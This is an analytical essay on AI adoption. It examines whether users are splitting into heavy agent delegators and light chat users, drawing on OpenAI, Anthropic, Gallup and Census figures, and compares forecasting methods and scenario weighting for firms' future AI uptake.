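| 4 | 14 | 78% | 0 | – |
| 7 | 20 | 90% | 0 | – |

Two workers have the same job and use the same agent, but one starts by delegating two more tasks than the other. Within seven months, she delegates everything she can, while the other has given up on delegating.

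Better models eventually remove this split. The second worker stays at zero only while a beginner's success rate is below 60%. If better models raise success rates by 8 points a year, as in the earlier adoption example, a beginner passes 60% after 15 months and gains from the first task. The split can persist as long as beginners fall short of the threshold and practised users exceed it. Practice adds 40 points in this example, so at 8 points a year that period lasts five years. If practice added only 4 points, it would last six months.

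The best available estimate is close to the smaller figure. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use. Anthropic suggests that people may get better through use, which would make the benefits of early adoption self-reinforcing. It also gives good reasons to doubt this explanation, since early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left before the comparison.

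The true effect of practice could also be larger than 4 points. Six months since signing up is a crude measure of experience because it groups daily users with people who tried Claude twice. There is probably also more to learn about using agents than about using chat. But Anthropic found that experienced users were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude, which counts against the idea that experience leads people from asking to delegating. This may be partly because coding work, along with some of the heaviest delegators, has been moving from the chat product to Claude Code.

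People can also diverge because they choose different tasks. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an adviser based on GPT-4. On average, access made no difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well raised their revenue by more than 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups got similar advice, but the weaker performers asked about harder and vaguer problems, where advice was less useful. If people judge an assistant by results like these, the stronger performers have good reason to use it more and the weaker ones have good reason to stop.

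Employers' support for AI can divide workers from the start. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, also in Imas, 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those without such support. Only a quarter of frontline staff had supportive leaders. Leaders may be more supportive where AI is more useful, so their support may not explain the whole gap. Access to AI tools does not guarantee use. Across 500 firms, only about half of the engineers had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm bought licences. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant to one of its own divisions, daily use spiked and then collapsed because staff had no protected time to learn. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that people who used AI little or not at all widely said they wanted to keep working as they do now.

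### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. To measure it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, the user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The heavier user used almost 3 times as many per message, so they probably sent a little over twice as many messages and asked for much more work in each.

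Comparing two users on the same plan was sensible because they have the same tools, but neither user's activity shows what those tools could do. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that its own employees average 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, so the overhang may be larger. It may also be smaller in some cases, because someone who gets what she needs from one well-chosen question has a low token count.

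For firms, OpenAI has published two series with different definitions:

| Source | Firms compared | Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* (2026) | 95th percentile and typical | Tokens per worker | 2× (April 2025) | 3.5× (a year later) |
| OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* | Top tenth and middle tenth, ranked monthly | Output tokens per active user | 2.6× (January 2026) | 8.3× (June 2026) |

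Both gaps widened, although the two series can't be combined into one trend. In the first, the number of messages explained only 36% of the difference, and most of the rest came from more output per message. In the second, the June gap ranged from 5.3-fold in manufacturing to 11.7-fold in information and technology. Use per person at typical firms also grew, to between 1.9 and 2.8 times its level a year earlier, depending on the industry.

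The strongest hint of two groups comes from OpenAI's data on Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts. Among engineers on business accounts, the average person produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the group's total tokens. This gap means that the engineers who use Codex produce far more tokens than the others. As a simplification, if each engineer used Codex for either everything or nothing, 26.8% of them would produce 88.3% of the tokens, or about 21 times as many per person as their colleagues. The same calculation for legal staff gives 11 times.

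So there may well be a divide between people who delegate to agents and people who only chat. But these averages don't show how usage is distributed. Some engineers surely do both, and usage could rise continuously from light to heavy.

### Why a large ratio does not show two peaks

Suppose three things determine how much someone uses AI: how many suitable tasks she has, how often she thinks of using the tool, and how demanding her requests are. A person who is twice the average on each will use eight times as much. When many such factors multiply, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of use follows the familiar bell curve. It has one peak and a long tail of heavy users. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, determines how far apart the users are:

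*95th percentile ÷ median = e^(1.645σ)*

A ratio of 7 requires σ = ln(7)/1.645, or about 1.18. If the median user in such a population consumes 100 units, a user at the 25th percentile consumes 45, one at the 75th consumes 222, and one at the 95th consumes 700. OpenAI's sevenfold gap is therefore consistent with a population that isn't split into two groups.

Two separate groups of users can produce a smaller ratio. If 60% of users cluster around 10 units and 40% around 40, with modest variation within each cluster (σ = 0.3), the 95th percentile is only about 4 times the median. A growing ratio also doesn't show that users are splitting into two groups. If the middle firm in OpenAI's top tenth represents that group, a distribution with a single peak could produce the rise from 2.6 to 8.3 by widening from a σ of 0.58 to 1.29.

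Part of the increase is probably because an agent that edits files and runs tests for an hour produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question, whatever the value of the result. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *How Organizations Use AI* that ChatGPT and other non-agentic products generated the overwhelming majority of business customers' tokens up to March 2026. By June, Codex generated 64% of them. The gap therefore widened at the same time as the product mix changed.

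A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. If users at a typical firm produce 100 tokens each in chat and users at a top firm produce 260, the gap is 2.6-fold, as it was in January. If 3% of users at the typical firm and 19% at the top firm then switch to agents and produce 21 times as many tokens as before, the averages become 160 and 1,248, and the gap grows to 7.8-fold. The top firm appears to have pulled far ahead, although about four-fifths of its users have changed nothing. The 3% and 19% are the shares who use "skills" (reusable instructions for agents), according to OpenAI, and the 21 comes from the estimate for engineers.

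Because the top firms are chosen again every month, a gap between them and typical firms can also appear when no firm stays ahead. If ten firms took turns having a month of heavy project work, each might use 800 units per person in that month and 100 in each of the other nine. The top firm would use 8 times as much as the typical one every month, even though all ten would use the same amount over the ten months. Real firms are surely not that alike, but OpenAI has not said how many of January's top firms were still at the top in June.

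OpenAI also sells the products it recommends for closing the gap. *From assistance to execution* (2026) advises firms to connect agents to company data and use them beyond engineering, and customers can request a benchmark of their own firm against the leaders. OpenAI released the January figures about countries alongside an expanded programme for governments. Outsiders can't check the numbers, though OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make them false. A heise online report, *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies*, made a similar complaint about an earlier OpenAI study, which surveyed 9,000 workers without disclosing the size or origin of the companies. To its credit, OpenAI wrote in its spring edition that nobody should read the gap between firms as "a fixed divide".

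### Surveys and independent records

The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. Two surveys taken after late 2025 provide evidence against a split. The late 2025 survey had suggested that one was forming, because daily use had risen from 10% to 12% while the share using AI at least a few times a year had stayed flat. In that survey, 49% never used AI at work. The table combines Gallup's own figures with totals from The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) for the first two surveys and from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) for the third.

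| How often | Late 2025 | February 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| A few times a week | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| A few times a month or a year | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Less often or never | 54% | 50% | 48% |

The middle rows together grew from 34% to 37%, while the bottom row shrank. If workers were splitting into two groups, the middle rows should have lost people to the top and bottom ones. The answers do peak at "never", but many of those people may have jobs where AI has little to offer, and there is no clear second peak among the answers above it. This test is limited because it measures only how often people use AI, so it counts someone who asks for a synonym every morning and someone who delegates a day's programming as the same kind of daily user.

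Kemp finds that frequent users also use AI for more kinds of work. For example, 22% of them use it for coding, compared with 8% of infrequent users. Among people who use AI for one or two purposes, 45% report that it makes them more productive, compared with 90% of those who use it for seven or more. This fits the idea that success encourages further use, but Kemp notes that the same pattern would arise if some jobs offered more opportunities to use AI.

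Few studies have published a full distribution of usage. One that did shows two peaks, but its users were not split into two groups. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Alibaba gave customer service staff an assistant that suggested replies. Of the workers with access, 17.9% never used it, 6.2% used it in every chat, and about three-quarters were in between. Workers at the two extremes had similar jobs and the same tool, so prices and licences cannot explain the difference. A share of chats cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so people with firm habits cluster at those limits.

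The other independent data are thinner:

- A hospital study, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), found that the fifth of users with the most tasks per active day did 59% of all the tasks. In the lognormal example above, the top fifth would account for about 63%, so this much concentration doesn't require two groups.
- In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), researchers sorted 109 software engineers into moderate users (58%) and "power users" (42%). They had told their clustering program to find two groups, and it would have found two in any data. The same method would divide a population by height into the tall and the short.
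- Among users in *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), one to five hours a week was the most common answer in every age group.
- Users in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, had tried an average of 5.7 out of 24 activities with chatbots, and the median was 5. That suggests only mild inequality in breadth.

Firms that have adopted AI also tend to use it narrowly. TechInformed cites a representative American survey in which nearly 60% of adopters used it in only one to three business functions.

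### Unused ability or a weak product

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, thinks light use of ChatGPT reflects a shortcoming of the product, whereas the idea of an overhang assumes that light users are missing something. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he calls use of ChatGPT "a mile wide but an inch deep". About 5% of users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. He argues that OpenAI talks about a gap between what models can do and what people do with them to avoid admitting that the product does not yet suit most of its users. A better model may not help someone who can't think of a use for a chatbot.

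Evans also says that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but his figures don't show that. Someone who sends 900 messages a year could be using it every day. His main point is still a good one, because we can't tell from token counts whether a lawyer has overlooked a useful tool or tried it and found it unhelpful.

If OpenAI is right that users mainly lack skill or habits, use should deepen the longer a firm has had the product. If Evans is right that the product is the main obstacle, use should deepen everywhere when a better one arrives. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, followed firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise at different times. Firms that had adopted it by June 2025 produced nearly four times as many tokens by March 2026, so use did deepen after purchase. But use accelerated among new and old customers alike in early 2026. Chatterji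 and colleagues infer that something affecting all customers was responsible, which favours Evans's emphasis on the product over a slow accumulation of skill. However, most of this growth took place in ordinary chat, which counts against his pessimism about better models.

Both explanations can be true of different people. Evans writes mainly about consumers, most of whom have no codebase to maintain or contracts to review. The case for an overhang is stronger inside firms. OpenAI reports that 19% of active Enterprise users have never tried data analysis and 14% have never used a reasoning model. But the other 86% have used a reasoning model, so it seems unlikely that a large group has never gone beyond the basics.

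### How long a split would last

The simplest way to settle whether there are two peaks would be to publish how many users fall at each level of use, from zero upwards, within one plan and one occupation. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, because an ordinary scale bunches light users together at the left and can make a second peak among heavy users too flat to see. Chat and agents need separate charts, or at least a measure other than tokens, such as how long the tasks people hand over would take a human. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other providers already have this information.

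Even a chart with two clear peaks would not show whether users stay in the same group. Suppose 80% of users are light and 20% are heavy every month. It could be that nobody ever moves between the groups. Or 10% of light users could become heavy each month while 40% of heavy users become light, so that 8% of all users move each way. In the second case, 72% of those who started as light users would have spent at least a month as heavy users after a year. Only records that track the same people over time can distinguish the two cases. The hospital data hint at a lot of movement, since 12% of the hospital's heaviest daily users used the tool on just one day.

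When people either adopt a tool fully or not at all, ordinary diffusion temporarily splits them into users and non-users, with about half in each group at the midpoint. Imas calls the two possible outcomes "catch-up", in which cheaper tools and training bring in the non-users, and "lock-in", in which early adopters keep extending their lead.

At OpenAI, departments that were slow to adopt Codex largely caught up with engineering by June 2026. In January, engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. The later departments reached about 20% by early April, then 75% within a month. By June, Codex accounted for over 90% of AI use in almost every department. Anyone who had surveyed the company in January would have found two groups. Johnston and colleagues note that staff had free, unlimited use and that the company ran training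 sessions during this period, so an insurance office should not expect the same pace. Still, OpenAI's experience shows that people who seem settled in light use can change quickly when obstacles are removed.

Outside OpenAI, the groups that started late are now adopting agents too. Between February and June 2026, the number of people using Codex each week on enterprise accounts grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with 5-fold in engineering. A small group can grow by a large multiple while adding relatively few people. If 10 lawyers and 10,000 engineers used Codex in February, 108-fold growth adds 1,070 lawyers and 5-fold growth adds 40,000 engineers. The average legal user on a business account still produced only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex in June. The figures rule out a simple version of lock-in in which people outside software stay with chat,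 but we can't infer much from them about how heavily the new users will use agents.

The geographic evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's data, the top five American states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026, while the top 20 countries' share rose from 45% to 48%. But states with lower use are catching up more slowly than before, and Anthropic now expects them to need five to nine years, up from an earlier estimate of two to five.

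A divide between people who delegate to agents and people who don't is plausible in mid-2026, but there is little evidence that it will be permanent. The measured benefit of practice is small compared with what a year of better models adds, and OpenAI's departments converged within months. A gap could persist if new ways to use AI keep appearing, each with its own set-up and skills. In one week of June 2026, 67% of Codex users on business accounts never had two agents working at once, while 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. By the time the rest have learned to delegate to one agent, the leaders may be managing twenty. Only records of individual users can show whether the leaders will be the same people each time.

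## Forecasting adoption when the speed is uncertain

Forecasters cannot wait for such records, so they have to use surveys of firms and workers, companies' revenue and national output statistics. These measures change at such different speeds that a correct forecast of one is little help in predicting the others.

### Users, depth, revenue and output

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, but about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Firm size explains part of the gap. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Some of the remaining gap may come from staff who use a chatbot without their employer counting it, though the two figures also come from different surveys.

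Depth of use lags behind adoption. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that just 18% used agents. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

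Output has changed least. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A forecaster who started from this 69% instead of the Census Bureau's 18% would think that most firms had already adopted AI.

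A European Central Bank survey shows that output can rise far less than the share of workers using AI. That share doubled in the euro area from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). The median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. But only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the saving across all workers was about 3.8% of hours. Output rises by less than that if people spend some of the saved time unproductively. Separate ECB research estimates that AI adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

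Revenue is the fastest of the four because it multiplies several things together:

*revenue = number of users × use per user × price per unit of use*

Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of American firms using AI has lately grown about 1.5-fold a year. If Anthropic's customer numbers had grown only that fast, revenue per customer would have had to rise nearly sevenfold a year. The company also won customers from rivals and sold to consumers and foreign firms, but tenfold revenue growth still doesn't mean that ten times as many people or firms have adopted AI.

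### The Census series and its changes of wording

The Census Bureau's business survey is frequent enough to test a forecast within months. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. A trend line through both figures would show a large jump, but much of it probably came from the broader question.

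The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. In the first results, the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The overall drop is therefore poor evidence that firms stopped using AI, although nobody has established that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers.

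The usable series runs between these two changes. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

### Three methods on the same data

Extending a trend requires only past values and a choice of line. A straight line through the first and last of those figures rises by 8.3 points a year and gives 33% for October 2027, while constant percentage growth gives 37%. The choice makes little difference over one year, but by October 2030 the straight line reaches 58% and constant growth reaches 121%, which is impossible. Extending a trend also cannot account for a cause that has not yet taken effect, such as a product that removes most of the set-up work.

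An S-curve fixes the impossible result by adding a ceiling:

*share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed and *t₀* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Early data are little help in estimating *K*, because a curve that levels off at 30% and one that levels off at 100% can pass through the same first points. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other information, and a wrong estimate causes the largest forecast errors in the later years.

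The threshold model needs the most inputs: how fast success rates rise, how widely firms' adoption thresholds vary, and where the average threshold lies. But it lets a forecaster work out what would happen if one of them changed. The example below uses the rounded figures of 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. It assumes normally distributed thresholds and a success rate that rises 8 points a year.

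1. In a normal distribution, 18% of firms lie below a point 0.915 standard deviations under the mean, and 22% lie below a point 0.772 under it.
2. The success rate therefore moved 0.143 standard deviations in eight months, while rising by 5.3 points.
3. One standard deviation is 5.3/0.143, or about 37 points.
4. Another year adds 8/37, or 0.215, which puts the success rate 0.557 standard deviations below the mean. About 29% of firms would have adopted by July 2027.

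If the standard deviation were 3 points instead, the same starting point of 22% would lead to about 97% by July 2027.

Surveys since July fit the wide spread better than the narrow one. The wide spread predicted about 23% adoption by early October, and the narrow one predicted about 40%. The actual figure was 24.6%. The narrow spread also fits earlier data poorly, since it implies that only about half a percent of firms used AI in November 2025. It cannot describe how American firms have adopted AI so far, so a forecaster who expects a sudden rise needs to name an event that would cause one.

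The wide spread predicted adoption much better, but its growth was a little too slow. One survey can be off by a point (the share fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in January and February), but every survey from August onwards was above the fitted curve. Refitting the model to the whole series, from 17.3% to 24.6%, gives a standard deviation of about 28 points. This raises the forecast for July 2027 from 29% to 33% and gives about 35% for October 2027.

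| Method, fitted to November 2025 and October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33% | 58% |
| Constant percentage growth | 37% | 121% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 30% | 28% | 30% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 50% | 33% | 47% |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100% | 35% | 71% |
| Thresholds, standard deviation of 28 points | 35% | 68% |

The last two rows are close because normally distributed thresholds and a steadily rising success rate also produce an S-curve. For comparison, the OECD estimates that 20.3% of firms in its mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025. It expects about 45% to use it by 2030, and more than 80% of large firms, assuming no increase in government support. These figures come from a Russian newspaper report, Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

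### Limits of the fitted forecast

The Census data cannot separate the pace of improvement from the spread of thresholds, because only their ratio affects the curve. A success rate rising 16 points a year and thresholds with a standard deviation of 55 points would fit as well as 8 and 28. The 8-point figure comes from the study by Mertens and colleagues, who tested short text answers without tools, so the true rate for agents in firms could be quite different. If the spread is 28 points and progress doubled to 16 points a year from now on, the forecast for October 2027 would rise from 35% to 46%.

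The maximum level of adoption is also uncertain. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms that have not adopted AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. If the current success rate is 70%, the fitted model puts the average threshold at 89% and about a third of firms above 100%, so only about 65% of firms would adopt even a perfect agent. Some owners who now see no use for AI may not have seen a product made for their trade, and their thresholds could fall if they do.

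Above all, the Census question counts any use of AI. A restaurant whose manager asks a chatbot to word an advertisement counts the same as an insurer whose AI agents settle claims. A forecast of delegation therefore needs to be fitted separately, to data on delegation. The Goldman Sachs figures suggest how much delegation and overall use can differ.

A new product could lower every threshold at once. In the earlier examples, cutting set-up costs from $1,000 to $100 lowered the threshold by 12 points for a firm with 50 tasks and by 30 points for one with 20. If such a product lowered all thresholds by 20 points in the coming year, on top of the usual progress, the fitted model would give 63% for October 2027 instead of 35%.

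### Combining a slow and a sudden scenario

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to the slow path and 30% to the sudden one. She allows for a standard deviation of 3 points around the slow forecast of 35% and 5 points around the sudden forecast of 63%. She can combine them by drawing both curves of probability, scaling each by its weight and adding them. The average of the result is

*0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 63 = 43%*

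The combined forecast has two peaks with very little probability between them. The chance that the true figure falls within 3 points of the average, 43%, is below 3%. A training company that hired enough staff for 43% adoption would have too many people in one scenario and too few in the other. It would probably do better to staff for 35% and plan in advance how to expand quickly. The median, about 37%, is near the slow scenario's peak and doesn't show that adoption could be sudden, so a forecaster should publish both scenarios with their weights.

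A forecast with two peaks describes uncertainty about a single number, here the share of firms that will use AI, while a population with two peaks consists of users who differ from one another. Either can occur without the other. A forecaster could be torn between adoption rates of 35% and 63% even if all adopters used AI about equally, or could be quite sure that half of all workers will delegate nearly everything to AI and the other half nothing.

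The total uncertainty has two parts:

*total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between their averages*

In the example, the first part is 14 and the second is 165, so more than 90% of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which scenario is right. Better estimates within either scenario would barely reduce it. The split is more even for forecasts of AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the experts' central guesses into one number leaves out both.

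The weights are a matter of judgement, and some forecasters decline to give any. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, and two other economists set out four scenarios for AI's economic effects without saying how likely each was. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Elmendorf thinks AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. That is a fair reason to treat the weights as tentative. But someone setting a budget has to assume some weights, and it is better to write them down.

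For the Census measure over the next year, a weight of about 10% on the sudden scenario is easier to defend than 30%. Several much stronger models and many new agents came out between November 2025 and October 2026, and the two-weekly series shows no jump after any of them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also found that fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where people use it, which suggests that thresholds vary widely even among people doing similar work. With a 10% weight, the average forecast is 38%. For delegation to agents, the sudden scenario deserves more weight because set-up and checking are a larger part of the effort, and a single product could reduce both.

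### The record of past forecasts

Firms' own plans have been a decent guide six months ahead, with errors in both directions. In the third quarter of 2023, American firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed. At the start of 2025, 9% of firms planned to use AI, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) shows that this forecast was about right. More recently, firms have been slightly too cautious. In surveys that ended in early May, reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, and by October the share had passed 23%.

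Forecasters have underestimated how fast benchmark performance improves. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from skilled amateur forecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend since 2019 but much slower than its trend since 2024.

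On real work, forecasts have erred in the other direction, by overestimating what models can do. Naam compares internal figures from two AI companies with predictions from benchmark scores. Models reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Still, someone who correctly predicted the benchmark scores could have greatly overestimated how much work a firm could hand over to models.

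Within about a year, the AI Futures Project has predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred. In August 2026, it estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. But it had been too cautious about coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved forward their forecasts for an "automated coder", which they define as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

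In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) estimated that date in three ways, using time horizons, the speed-up programmers get from AI, and company revenue. They combined the results in a weighted mixture and found it somewhat encouraging how well the three agreed. But each method set a parameter in the same larger model, and the same people chose the inputs, so the agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would have been. The forecasts were also very wide. Lifland's gave a 10% chance by June 2027, a median of January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070.

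By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had changed their forecast, after METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August model had given this less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The revision may turn out to be an overreaction. Outsiders still cannot check much of METR's evidence, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Naam adds that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

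The group's revenue method is the closest of the three to a forecast of adoption. Revenue at the leading AI company had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which at the index's recent pace means tenfold a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow and chose a current rate of five to seven times a year, or tenfold every 14 to 17 months. It is too early to tell whether they were right. The method can fail even with a perfect forecast of capability, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

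### Observations that should change the weights

A forecaster should decide in advance what would count as evidence for each scenario. These observations bear on adoption over the next year or two:

| Observation | Shift towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Census share is well above 29% by April 2027 | Sudden | The refitted slow path gives 29% for that month |
| The share of firms planning to use AI pulls further ahead of current use (recently by 3 or 4 points) | Sudden | More firms are close to their thresholds |
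| Non-adopters keep saying that AI doesn't apply to them | Slow | The ceiling may be low |
| One product lets most firms in a trade start within days | Sudden | Set-up costs fall for all of them together |
| Use of agents among small firms stays near 18% while general use rises | Slow, for delegation | People are adding chatbots without handing over work |
| Task lengths inside AI companies catch up with benchmark extrapolations | Sudden | Success on real work is rising faster than it has so far |
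| Costly failures lead insurers or regulators to demand more checking | Slow | Thresholds rise |
| Most workers in an occupation adopt within a few months of each other | Sudden | Thresholds there are close together |

Some striking news should barely change the weights. A record benchmark score is weak evidence about firms unless success on their own tasks rises too. A jump in revenue may come from existing customers running agents for longer, which is evidence of deeper use but not of more adopters. A jump in the survey just after its wording changes should count for almost nothing until several later surveys confirm it.

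The size of each shift depends on how much more likely the observation is in one scenario than in the other:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if sudden ÷ chance if slow)*

If the sudden scenario starts with a probability of 10%, its odds are 1 to 9. An observation four times as likely in that scenario as otherwise raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 64%. But two answers from the same Census survey are not independent, so a forecaster who counted both in full would become overconfident.

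A plan should also work if the forecaster has given too much weight to the fast or the slow scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, criticises plans that need more time than a fast scenario allows, and those that have no fallback if the decisive events come after 2027. He is writing about superintelligence, but the advice also suits a firm choosing software. The firm could sign a one-year contract instead of a five-year one, and spend the year collecting a few hundred of its own tasks with known answers. It could then test a new agent on them and tell within days whether the agent has crossed the firm's threshold.
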